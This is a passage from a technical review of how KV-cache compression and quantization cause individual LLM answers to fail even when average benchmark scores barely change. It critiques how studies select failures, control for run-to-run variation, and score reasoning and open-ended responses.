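Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *RAVEL-KV*, avoid some of these problems by using an absolute limit and counting every request. They ran Mistral-7B on 1,331 English requests from nine LongBench tasks. They tested four eviction methods, each with five limits on the number of tokens kept, and counted how often the score fell by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. It did so in 16.26% of the 26,620 combinations of request and compressed setting. The original model's mean score was 51.15. These are the results for the largest and smallest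 caches:

| Method | Mean score, 4,096 tokens kept | Requests losing over 10 points | Mean score, 256 tokens kept | Requests losing over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 50.89 | 1.13% | 46.33 | 16.30% |
| Ada-KV | 50.90 | 1.65% | 47.42 | 15.85% |
| PyramidKV | 50.61 | 1.65% | 45.95 | 17.66% |
| L2Norm | 41.13 | 18.03% | 13.81 | 59.05% |

Large losses were rare for three of the methods when the cache kept 4,096 tokens, partly because some prompts were shorter than that and lost no tokens. With 256 tokens, SnapKV's mean score fell by 4.8 points, but about one request in six lost more than 10 points. The averages and the counts of large losses rank the methods in nearly the same order, so in this study the average was a reasonable guide to choosing a method, though it showed little about how the losses were spread among requests.

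The overall figure of 16.26% depends heavily on which methods and cache sizes the study included, and it was also calculated without a rerun of the original. An absolute limit of 10 points can also miss damage to summaries that a reader would notice, because a summary that scored 0.30 would have to lose a third of its score to count.

Running the original model twice could give a fairer threshold for each task. An engineer could find the drop in score between the two runs that only 1% of examples exceed, then count how many examples exceed it after compression. If compression had no effect, about 1% would exceed it in every task, whatever the scoring scale.

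### Task shares and failure rates

A breakdown of the negatives by task doesn't show which tasks are fragile unless it also gives how many examples in each task could have failed. Question answering makes up 1,550 of LongBench's 4,750 examples, so it would supply about a third of the negatives even if compression harmed every task equally.

The second step changes these proportions again. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo found the right passage in 71% of the English retrieval examples but counted passages correctly in only 4.5% of the counting examples. Each set has 200 examples, so the second step would keep 142 retrieval examples and 9 counting examples. Counting could then supply at most nine negatives, however badly compression affected it.

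Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVDiagnosis*, provide the numbers needed to correct for this. They tested eight compression methods on Qwen3-8B, most at three strengths, and counted how often a right answer became wrong. Each attempt on a question that the original got right counts as one chance to fail:

| Test | Chances to fail | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
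| RULER, 8K tokens | 22,264 | 5,970 | 47.7% | 26.8% |
| RULER, 16K tokens | 21,873 | 5,396 | 43.1% | 24.7% |
| HotpotQA | 3,404 | 827 | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| Qasper (questions on research papers) | 1,357 | 327 | 2.6% | 24.1% |

RULER accounts for 91% of these failures only because it has far more questions; the failure rates are nearly equal across the tests. The tests still differ in ways that a single rate can't show, such as how strongly each compression method affects them. Gao and colleagues' finding about summarization and question answering also needs to be restated as failure rates before it can support a claim that compression harms those tasks more than others.

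### Testing one compressor on another's failures

Gao and colleagues recommend their negatives as a benchmark for existing and future compression methods. Such a benchmark is biased, because a compressor can do well on another compressor's failures without being better. Suppose compressors A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions that the original gets right, and they share 20 of those failures. On A's 100 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. On B's failures, the scores are reversed. A test made only from A's failures would also miss the 80 questions on which B alone fails. Qiu and colleagues raise the same objection. They run every method on all the questions, then select failures separately for each method.

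Something similar may have happened with the Llama model's code negatives. H2O scored 57.2 and StreamingLLM 61.3, about twice KIVI's 30.0, although both had lower overall LongBench averages than KIVI. We would expect this if the code examples had been chosen because KIVI and GEAR failed on them. The study doesn't identify which compressors were used to select the examples, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

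A new version of the same compressor also has an unfair advantage when it is tested on the old version's failures. Small details of how a copy is made can change which answers flip, as Rane found with image networks. If an engineer changes a setting in KIVI and retests it on its old failures, some of them will probably disappear by chance, and the change may have caused just as many new failures elsewhere.

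### Using negative samples with proper controls

The comparison between the FP8 cache and the rerun provides a control that supports Gao and colleagues' main claim that some requests get much worse while the average hardly moves. This claim doesn't depend on the size of the drops. Their breakdown by task also helps engineers decide where to look first. They can read the failed summaries and answers to check whether the compressed model lost a fact or only changed its wording.

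The negatives can also serve as a stress test for repairs, because they gather cases that take a lot of work to find in a full benchmark. A repair that recovers none of them probably doesn't address the problem. Even if it recovers many, the engineer still has to run the full benchmark to look for new failures, and rerun the old compressor under slightly different conditions to see how many negatives recover without any repair.

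To measure the damage, the engineer needs to run both the original and the compressed model at least twice, using the first pair of runs to select the negatives and the second to measure the loss. The two pairs use different batch sizes because repeating a run under identical conditions may reproduce the same errors. If the original and compressed models scored 52 and 29 on the selected examples in the first pair but 48 and 36 in the second, the lasting loss would be 12 points, not 23.

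Applying the same rule to the two runs of the original model also shows how many negatives appear without compression. Reporting this baseline beside the compressor's count, by task and as a share of the examples that passed the filter, would show where compression causes more failures than an ordinary rerun. Swapping the original and compressed models in the rule would also count the examples that improved by the same standard. For a compressor such as KIVI, whose average didn't fall, there could be as many improvements as negatives.

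## Tracing failed requests to their causes and predicting them

An engineer who finds a failed request still has to work out what to change. Storing the cache at higher precision can't restore a deleted passage, and keeping more tokens won't help if the cache still held the right passage but the model gave it too little attention. Qiu and colleagues designed their study of compressed caches to tell such causes apart.

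### Every compressor on every question

The study used 2,600 questions, 2,200 of them from RULER. Qwen3-8B got 2,126 of them right with its full cache. The eight compressors, at up to three strengths each, gave 23 settings. Running every question at each setting produced 59,800 compressed runs.

StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA and KeyDiff delete single tokens. AdaKV does too, but deletes more in some attention heads (parallel units within a layer, each with its own keys and values) than in others. ChunkKV deletes blocks of 20 tokens. ThinK keeps every token but drops some channels of its key, and QuantizedCache rounds the keys and values. The published counts give these shares of the original's right answers lost:

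| Compressor | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantizedCache (8, 4 and 2 bits) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 87.2% |
| TOVA | 1.1% | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| AdaKV | 1.3% | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| SnapKV | 2.0% | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| ThinK | 2.8% | 98.3% | not supported |
| KeyDiff | 5.9% | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| ChunkKV | 18.1% | 35.6% | 51.0% |
| StreamingLLM | 29.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% |

For every compressor except QuantizedCache, the three strengths correspond to keeping 75%, 50% and 25% of the tokens or key channels. At the light setting, the first four compressors in the table stayed within 0.3 points of the original's average score, but SnapKV lost 2.5 times as many right answers as QuantizedCache.

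Across all settings, 12,520 of 48,898 right answers (25.6%) became wrong. Few users would see a rate that high, because the total includes settings that nobody would choose. ThinK at medium strength and the 2-bit cache produced 31% of the failures, and StreamingLLM, which deletes the middle of a text regardless of content, produced another 27%. Under the other 18 settings, 13.6% of right answers became wrong.

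Comparing outputs one by one also exposed a software error. A ninth compressor, PyramidKV, gave exactly the same output as SnapKV in all 7,800 runs. The study's tracking code had bypassed the step that makes the two different, so Qiu and colleagues left PyramidKV out.

### Measuring what changed in a failed run

Each question comes with its evidence marked, meaning the passages that support the right answer. Qiu and colleagues used this to measure three things in each failed run:

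- **Evidence coverage** is how much of the evidence stayed in the cache. A passage counts as covered in one attention head if at least half its tokens remain there, and coverage is the average over all passages and heads. With two passages and four heads, if one passage survives in all four heads and the other in one, coverage is 5/8, or 0.63.
- **Attention retention** is the attention that the compressed model pays to the evidence while answering, divided by the attention that the original pays to it.
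- **Likelihood drift** is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer's tokens when both models read the same text. A drift of 1 means that a typical token has 37% of its former probability.

Likelihood drift can be measured for every compressor, but the other two can't:

| Compressor | Evidence coverage | Attention retention |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA, KeyDiff | Yes | Yes |
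| AdaKV | Yes | No |
| ChunkKV | Estimated from its blocks | No |
| ThinK, QuantizedCache | No | Yes |

ThinK and QuantizedCache keep an entry for every token, so coverage would always be complete, however inaccurate the entries were. When the right answer was "Groningen Meaning Bank", ThinK at medium strength made the model repeat the word "The", with a likelihood drift of 15.4.

These measurements can separate failures that look the same in the scores. In one RULER question, the original model answered QDVHI, and the model with StreamingLLM answered Q, R, S, T, U. Coverage was zero, and the model seems to have continued the alphabet. In another, the model with KeyDiff copied a 32-character code but got three characters wrong. Coverage was 0.96, but the evidence received only 1.5% of the attention it got in the original model.

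### How often the evidence was missing

Coverage was low (below 0.5) in 40.3% of all failures and partial (0.5 to 0.9) in 22.9%, or 63.2% in total. These percentages count failures from the two compressors for which coverage doesn't apply. Among the six that delete tokens, 94% of failures had low or partial coverage. Another 17.0% of all failures came from ThinK or QuantizedCache and had a likelihood drift of at least 1. Several warning signs appeared at once in 12.4%, and the remaining groups were small.

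Low coverage on failed requests doesn't prove that missing evidence caused the failures. A compressor that keeps a quarter of the tokens will have low coverage on many questions that the model still gets right. SnapKV kept nearly 80% of the original model's correct answers at its strong setting. Coverage is also an average over heads, so a passage could disappear from most heads but survive in the few that the model uses to find it. *EchoKV* (2026), which proposes a way to keep more of the evidence, also cautions that retaining evidence doesn't necessarily change an answer.

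Qiu and colleagues therefore compared the failures with 4,936 compressed runs in which the answer stayed right. They report each measure's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure rates worse on that measure than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.75 for coverage, 0.82 for attention retention and 0.85 for likelihood drift. Missing evidence was more common among failures, but it was a weaker sign than the other two. The comparison favors drift, which describes the failure more than it explains it, because a model that gives the right answer less probability is more likely to write something else.

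Tests on Falcon3-7B and Mistral-Small-24B produced almost the same ranking of eviction settings by coverage, as expected, since keeping fewer tokens lowers coverage in any model. Damage from rounding varied much more across models. On the 16K-token RULER questions that failed with QuantizedCache, average drift was 2.15 for Qwen, 0.35 for Falcon and 0.02 for Mistral.

### Repairing the suspected cause

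A better test of a cause is to remove it and see whether the right answer returns. Qiu and colleagues ran this test on 104 failures whose only warning sign was that attention to the evidence had fallen below half its original level. Eight of these failures disappeared when the researchers switched to the attention software needed for the test, so some failures are run-to-run variation.

In the other 96, they added log 4 to the match score of each surviving evidence token. This multiplies the token's weight by four before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1, so a token with 5% of the attention would get about 17% if it were the only one boosted. The boost repaired 28 answers (29.2%). A sham boost, applied to the same number of tokens outside the evidence, repaired 6 (6.3%). In 23 cases only the evidence boost worked, and in one case only the sham did, a difference very unlikely to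 be due to chance (McNemar's test). The evidence boost broke 3 of 92 answers that were still correct after compression.

The sham boost matters because any disturbance can flip a close answer. Its low success rate shows that the real boost helped by increasing attention to the evidence. But the test covers less than 1% of all failures, and most of those stayed wrong. The boost isn't a practical repair because the software has to know where the evidence is. Qiu and colleagues describe their categories as signatures, not causal labels, and they didn't test a repair on the largest group, the failures with missing evidence.

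In *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether deleting tokens had caused wrong answers by putting the tokens back. They used invented ten-turn chats in which the user mentions one personal fact per turn, such as a door code, and cut the cache to 25% before asking about a fact. For 94 answers that a warning signal had flagged, they then restored a tenth of the text. When the restored text included the passage with the fact, 89% of the answers were right, compared with 18% when they restored random passages of the same total length. In these chats, the missing fact clearly caused most failures.

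*KVFetch* (Dong, 2026) found that eviction can also delete part of a fact. One RULER task asks for a long code hidden in 16K tokens of text. With a version of SnapKV that kept 20% of the tokens, Qwen2.5-7B got 0.8% of the codes right, compared with 99.2% without eviction. It usually began correctly and copied about 11 of 31 tokens before its first mistake, because eviction had kept the start of the code and deleted the rest. Dong's software stores rare strings separately and fetches the next few tokens as the model copies, which raised the score to 78.4%. With TOVA, another eviction method, the software raised the score only from 0 to 3.2%, because TOVA had also deleted the start of the code and the model couldn't find the place to copy from.

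Dong attributes 86% of the eviction method's loss on RULER to interrupted copying. That figure includes the entire loss on every task that improved. Fetching the tokens recovered about a third of the loss, which is a safer estimate of how much this repair can explain. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) reports that an ideal index for choosing what to fetch would preserve 99% of the original's quality even when the processor holds only 1/32 of the cache.

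Some failures have causes other than missing facts. *EpiKV* (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning while eviction shrinks the cache. Among answers that finished, the error rate was about the same as without eviction. The extra errors came from answers that looped until they reached the length limit.

### Similar scores, different failures

SnapKV and TOVA had almost the same average score over all settings, 84.8 and 85.7, but they often failed on different questions. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of questions on which both failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. On HotpotQA at the strong setting, SnapKV lost 22 right answers and TOVA lost 17. The reported overlap was 0.22, so both methods failed on seven of the same questions. Switching from SnapKV to TOVA would therefore have fixed 15 answers and broken 10 others.

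The overlap was at most 0.385 in 11 of the 12 combinations of test and strength. Two equally long lists of failures with an overlap of 0.385 still share more than half their entries. The exception was Qasper at the strong setting, where the overlap was 0.70, but this comes from only ten questions. Without a rerun of the original, it is unclear how many of the unshared failures come from run-to-run variation, particularly at the light setting, where failures are rare.

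### Predicting a large loss in advance

If different compressors fail on different requests, software could in principle pick one that works for each request. In an example from Rehman and Shafique, the model has to find the passage that matches a summary. With 512 tokens kept, it succeeded with SnapKV and failed with the other three eviction methods.

They trained a predictor to estimate the chance that a request's score would fall by more than 10 points. It uses only information available before compression: the task, the eviction method, the number of tokens to keep, the length of the prompt, and simple counts such as the number of digits and question marks. They tested it only on requests absent from its training data.

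The predictor had an AUROC of 0.87 for identifying which combinations of request and setting lost more than 10 points. The share of its warnings that were correct, averaged from the strictest threshold to the loosest, was 0.59. Random warnings would score 0.16, because 16% of combinations lost more than 10 points.

Much of this success probably comes from knowing the setting. L2Norm with 256 tokens caused a large loss on 59% of requests, and SnapKV with 4,096 tokens on 1%. A predictor that ignored the request and always gave the setting's overall rate would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the eight settings with the largest and smallest caches. Knowing the task should raise this further, since some tasks depend more on the deleted text. Rehman and Shafique don't report how well their predictor works without knowing the setting and task, or within a single task and setting.

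An engineer who has already chosen a setting needs to know how well the predictor works within that setting. With SnapKV and 256 tokens, for example, about one request in six had a large loss, and the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the predictor could pick out those requests.

### Choosing a setting for each request

Rehman and Shafique also calculated the best result possible from choosing a setting for each request. Their "oracle" uses the actual scores under every setting to select the smallest cache that loses no more than 10 points. It deletes 94% of the tokens on average and keeps the full cache for only two of the 1,331 requests.

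No real system could match the oracle, because it would have to run all 20 compressed settings and know the right answer. The oracle also benefits from luck, since one of 20 attempts may score well by chance. If the original model scored 10 points or less on a request, no setting can lose more than 10, so even a useless answer counts as safe.

A selector without this knowledge, which Rehman and Shafique tried only as a diagnostic, deleted 96% of the tokens but caused large losses on 15.8% of requests. Using Ada-KV with 256 tokens for every request would have caused such losses on 15.9%, so choosing per request gained almost nothing. All these results come from one older model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and prompts of at most 16,000 tokens. The reported savings also count deleted tokens, not the memory actually freed.

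Wang, Li and Bostandoost (2026) measured memory directly in *MetaKV*. They found that RocketKV, which nominally shrinks the cache 32-fold, lowered peak cache memory only from 34.5 to 30.6 MB, probably because it first has to hold the whole prompt.

*MetaKV* chooses among ten settings for Llama-3.1-8B, one of which is no compression. The user sets limits on time and memory, and small predictors estimate which settings will stay within them. If the uncompressed cache fits, the software uses it. Otherwise it takes the mildest setting of each method that fits and chooses the one most likely to give a right answer. The best choice depends on the task, as these accuracies for two strong settings with similar memory use show:

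| Task | Uncompressed | 2-bit cache (KVQuant) | 20% of tokens kept (H2O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 64.6% | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| ARC (science questions) | 56.2% | 52.6% | 33.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 79.9% | 77.3% | 72.1% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 57.5% | 45.5% | 43.8% |

Rounding did more harm than eviction in arithmetic but less on science questions, so any fixed choice between them would be wrong for one of the two tasks. *MetaKV* raised the share of prompts answered correctly within both limits by about 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 13.5, compared with the best single setting.

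Most of that gain probably came from avoiding unnecessary compression. With a 30 MB limit, the best single setting was H2O with 20% of the tokens, and the fixed policy applied it even to short prompts whose uncompressed cache would have fitted. *MetaKV* left 68% of prompts uncompressed under the same limit. Its predictor of right answers had an AUROC of only 0.70. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple rule that always uses the mildest setting that fits, which would have shown whether the predictor was needed. The prompts averaged only about 260 tokens, judging by the size of the cache, so the result may not hold for long documents.

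### Limiting how many requests fail

Predicting individual failures is difficult, but a developer can limit how often they happen. In *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) also count a loss of more than 10 points as a failure and allow it on at most 5% of requests. They start by keeping 80% of the cache and test each setting on 1,200 sample requests, 100 from each of 12 LongBench tasks. Each time a setting passes, they delete another 5% of the cache. They stop at the first setting that doesn't pass and use the one before it.

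A setting passes if it has at most 47 failures, or 3.9%. The limit is below 60 failures, which would be exactly 5%, because a setting with a true failure rate of 5% could easily produce fewer than 60 by luck. The chance that it would produce 47 or fewer is less than 5%.

A cache limit that is safe for one kind of task may not be safe for another. For Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench, SnapKV passed with 75% of the cache and a newer method, Layer-DefensiveKV, passed with 35%. On new requests, SnapKV failed 2.5% of the time and Layer-DefensiveKV failed 4.0% of the time. On RULER with 32K tokens, SnapKV failed on 10.4% of requests even with 80% of the cache, so the procedure fell back to the full cache.

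The 5% limit applies to the whole mix of tasks, not to each task or request. On RULER, Layer-DefensiveKV failed on 3.5% of all new requests but on 29% of requests for the most common words in a text. Task averages can also hide large losses. On one set of code-completion problems, the same method raised the mean score from 71.0 to 75.2, yet 3% of requests lost more than 10 points. The failure rate also looks better when the original model is weak because, as Kang and colleagues point out, requests on which it scores zero can never count as failures. It scored zero on 253 of the 1,200 new LongBench requests.

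### Finding the answers that eviction damaged

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it, using low confidence as a warning sign. Xie and Alanwar tested this on about 74,000 answers, mostly to LongBench questions. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens predicted wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80. But it barely distinguished wrong answers caused by eviction from those the model would also have got wrong with a complete cache. The AUROC for that distinction was 0.54 for inputs of 6K tokens and 0.47 for 16K, because a hard question lowers confidence whether or not the cache is complete.

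They also prove that the damage from an ordinary eviction rule can't be measured from the remaining cache if the rule ignores tokens' values when choosing which to keep, because the cache would look the same whatever the deleted values were. Their alternative always keeps the most important tokens, plus a random sample of the rest drawn with known probabilities. As in an opinion poll, the differences among the sampled tokens give an estimate of the error from leaving the others out.

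This estimate was poor at predicting wrong answers in general (0.56 and 0.57) but better than confidence at identifying those caused by eviction (0.75 and 0.73). Xie and Alanwar checked it against the original's answers to the questions that failed at 6K tokens. When these failures were ranked by the estimate, the original had been right on 32% of the third most linked to eviction and 14% of the third least linked to it. Ranking them by confidence gave 23% in both groups. The estimate is therefore the better guide when a server can rerun only some requests with the full cache, although about two-thirds of the failures most linked to eviction would still be wrong after a rerun.

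## Losses that scoring the final answer misses

A compressed model's response can get worse without a flip, because most scorers read only part of it. Suppose a coat costs £80, a sale takes off 25% and a voucher takes off another £10. The answer key reads: "25% of £80 is £20, which leaves £60. Taking off another £10 leaves £50. The answer is 50." Here are two invented solutions and their scores:

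| | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | After the sale, the coat is £60. With the voucher, it is £50. The answer is 50. | 25% of £80 is £30, which leaves £50. The answer is 50. |
| Final number | 1 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L against the key | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Check of each step | No errors | Fails at the first step |

The compressed model gets the discount wrong and leaves out the voucher, but the two mistakes cancel, so scoring only the final number shows no difference. Word overlap gives the broken solution a higher score because its phrasing is closer to the key's. Only the last check, which requires a person or another model to read the whole solution, detects the problem.

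Scoring can also be strict or lenient about format. On GSM8K, strict matching requires the answer in a set format, while flexible matching accepts the right number even outside that format. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that quantization made some Qwen models less reliable at using the expected format, though the number could still be recovered. Software that reads only that format would treat some of those right answers as failures.

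### Conversations scored by another model

Open-ended responses have no final number, so researchers often ask a second language model to grade them. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way in the MT-Bench test mentioned earlier. These are the average scores, out of 10, for all five models:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Yi-6B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.38 | 6.52 | 7.43 | 6.19 | 7.39 |
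| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 6.38 | 6.52 | 7.23 | 6.09 | 7.34 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 6.38 | 6.54 | 7.06 | 5.94 | 7.22 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.38 | 6.86 | 7.00 | – | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 6.02 | 6.46 | 6.80 | 5.75 | 7.16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 6.02 | 6.44 | 6.94 | 6.10 | 7.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 6.32 | 6.81 | 7.02 | 5.84 | 7.19 |

Of the 28 compressed versions, 21 scored below their originals. The most consistent losses came from 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ, which lowered all five models' scores. The losses were larger in the second turn, where the model has to build on its first response, and reached 10% for Llama-2-70B.

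Individual score differences are harder to interpret. GPTQ with 8-bit weights flipped almost no answers on MMLU, yet this version of Llama-2-70B scored 0.2 points below the original on the conversation test. If the difference between two models' scores on a conversation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over the test's 80 conversations would be $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$. A drop of 0.2 could then easily be due to chance, but the drop of 0.63 with 4-bit GPTQ probably wouldn't be. All six compressed versions of Llama-2-70B are also compared with the same original score, so if the original scored unusually well by chance, all six could look worse.

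Dutta and colleagues also read responses from Llama-2-70B and its 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes versions. They describe ten of about 30 prompts with similar problems. One prompt asks what happens to the orbit of a satellite whose speed decreases. The original model correctly answered that a slower circular orbit has a larger radius and a longer period, but both compressed versions gave a smaller radius and justified it with incorrect physics. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit version capitalized the second word of each sentence instead. It also included a 1954 book in a list limited to books published after 1980.

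These are real mistakes that a multiple-choice test would miss. But the ten prompts were chosen because they showed problems, so, like Gao and colleagues' negative samples, they can't give a failure rate. The original model also failed one of the ten, and the 4-bit version correctly answered another that the 8-bit version got wrong. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their reading was subjective and may not be representative.

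Lee, Park and colleagues (*Exploring the Trade-Offs*, 2025) ran MT-Bench on newer models with up to 405 billion weights and broke down the scores by subject. Quantization lowered scores most in coding and in science and engineering, while reasoning scores rose by about one point. When they read the responses, they found that GPT-4, which scored them, often marked code down for fewer examples or comments. It gave higher scores to shorter reasoning answers, which the quantized models tended to write. Some of the score changes therefore reflect style more than correctness.

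GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer to a reasoning question, which raised the quantized models' scores, and rejected correct answers to science questions from both original and quantized models. Each of the eight subjects has only ten conversations, or 20 responses, so misjudging one response by 9 points changes the subject's average by 0.45. Two such mistakes would account for most of the gain in reasoning. In the humanities, the original Llama-3.3-70B scored close to 10, leaving little room for better responses to score higher.

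Judge models can be accurate on narrower questions. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, used GPT-4o to judge some of its safety and reliability tests. On a sample of 200 responses judged by GPT-4o or a smaller classifier, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 97% of the time. But if a judge makes independent errors on 3% of responses, about 6% of pairs will appear to flip even when the two models' responses are equally good.

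### Right answers with missing steps

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) looked for damage in the reasoning that leads to an answer. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC, StrategyQA (questions that require several facts) and LogiQA (formal logic). They ran each model in 32-bit, 16-bit and 4-bit precision, for a total of 30,000 written solutions. They report that accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. In the published 4-bit results, the largest drop is 2.4 points.

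A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, saw each question, its right answer and the solution, and assigned one of six labels. To check the labels, the researchers had a second model label 600 solutions:

| Label | Final answer | Meaning | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Right | All steps shown and sound | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | Right | Steps missing or impossible to verify | 82.2% |
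| Shortcut collapse | Wrong | Skips a required step or makes an unjustified leap | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | Wrong | Reasons correctly from a false assumption | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | Wrong | Reaches the right answer, then continues past it | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | Wrong | Carries one early error through sound steps | 0.0% |

Two people also labelled 300 solutions and agreed on 93% of them. All 21 disagreements were about whether a right answer was hollow. This shows that people can apply the categories fairly consistently, but the study doesn't report how often the model's labels matched theirs. Two of its published examples raise further doubts because they mark right answers as wrong. One answer is 150 miles for the distance a car travels in 2.5 hours at 60 mph, and the other is 48 for the total held by two people with 12 and 36 marbles.

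The main question is whether compression made hollow answers more common. These are their rates in percent:

| Model | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0 | 31.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 30.8 | 30.1 | 30.2 |

Hollow answers were no more common in the 4-bit versions than in the 16-bit originals, except in Ministral, where the 4-bit rate was 0.1 points higher. In the smallest model, they became much less common after quantization while accuracy hardly changed, so the labels imply that the 4-bit version gave more complete solutions than the original. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes an "increase" under 4-bit quantization.

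Oladri and colleagues attribute the change to model size, because it was significant only in the 3B and 8B Llama models. But the 8B model is larger than the two 7B models, which they classify as unchanged. The 8B model's drop came almost entirely between 32 and 16 bits. Meta publishes that model's weights in 16 bits, so running them in 32 bits should make little difference. A change in software or labelling is a more likely cause. The reported $p$ of 0.49 for Qwen can't be right, since a fall from 15.9% to 10.6% over 2,000 solutions would be highly significant.

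The study has better evidence that the smallest model fails differently at 4 bits. Shortcut collapse rose from 44% of its wrong answers at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits, and the two labelling models agreed fairly well on that category. But there is no figure for 16 bits, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from 4-bit rounding.

Other methods depend less on judging how much working is enough. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026), a study of medical models, removes direct mentions of the chosen answer from a model's explanation. It then gives the same model the question, the options and the remaining explanation, and checks whether it recovers its own answer. Failure suggests that the explanation gave little support to the choice, though a compressed model may also fail because it reads a sound explanation badly. The test also needs a baseline without the explanation,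 because a model may recover its answer from the question and options alone.

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) instead compares the original model's solution with the quantized model's to find the first step where the quantized model goes wrong. Five judge models vote on the type of error. If at least three agree, the annotator normally accepts their verdict, and otherwise assesses the error independently. This procedure would identify the £30 discount as the first error in the coat example, although its main use is to explain wrong final answers.

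### Long chains of reasoning

Tests that require several steps can reveal losses that knowledge tests miss, even when both are scored only on the final answer. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues found that a 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.8% of the original's score on knowledge benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compression lowered the score from 30.2% to 22.0%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 3.4 points on those problems with the same method, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

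*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models trained to write long chains of reasoning. It describes 4-bit weights as nearly lossless for the Llama-based models, but 3-bit weights lowered their accuracy by more than 7%. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* examined what goes wrong at 3 bits. A 1.5-billion-weight model made 72 errors on MATH-500 before compression and 265 after 3-bit AWQ quantization. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

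The original model reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its errors, compared with 139 for the 3-bit version. This increase accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors, or 62%. The 3-bit version could often still solve the problem but kept generating doubts about its solution, and the average response grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Making 50 hesitation words such as "wait" less likely reduced these errors by up to 58%, which supports this explanation. The drop in accuracy revealed the damage, but not that many of the lost answers were still in the text.

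Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, separate two failures in 2-bit models. The model either starts repeating itself before it finds any answer, or finds an answer but doesn't stop. They record where the first answer appears, whether the reasoning ends properly and whether the model repeats itself. They also used software to detect repetition and then either use an earlier answer or switch to the original model, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Some of that gain came from the original model, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the 2-bit model had already found.

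They also show that a short limit on response length can hide the problem. On a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the original Qwen3-32B more accurate. The 2-bit version's accuracy barely changed, but its responses became much longer. A test with the shorter limit would therefore understate both the loss of accuracy and the computation needed to run the compressed model.

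### Longer responses from compressed caches

Extra length can be a loss even when every answer is right, because the user waits longer and the server does more work. Gao and colleagues measured it on 1,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with versions using a compressed KV cache, all at temperature 1, where the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. For comparison, they also ran the original at temperatures of 0.9 and 1.1:

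| Change from the original at temperature 1 | At least 50% longer | At least 50% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9, no compression | 27.5% | 20.8% |
| Temperature 1.1, no compression | 31.4% | 21.3% |
| KIVI | 24.5% | 10.9% |
| GEAR | 27.1% | 6.8% |
| H2O | 21.3% | 9.5% |
| StreamingLLM | 26.4% | 16.5% |

Under every compressor, more than 20% of responses grew by at least half, but a small change in temperature did the same to an even larger share. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show that compression caused a fifth of responses to grow that much. However, the compressors shortened fewer responses than the temperature change did. With GEAR, four times as many responses grew as shrank, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times as many in the temperature runs. These results support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that compression produces longer responses, but only as a tendency, and a weaker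 one than the 20% figure suggests.

The two thresholds also count increases in length more readily than decreases. A response that goes from 400 to 600 tokens counts as longer, but one that goes from 600 to 400 doesn't count as shorter, because it loses only a third. Comparing two runs of the same model would therefore show more responses getting longer than shorter. Cutoffs of 1.5 times and two-thirds of the original length would treat both directions equally. A second run of the original model at temperature 1 would also be a better control, since changing the temperature can affect length.

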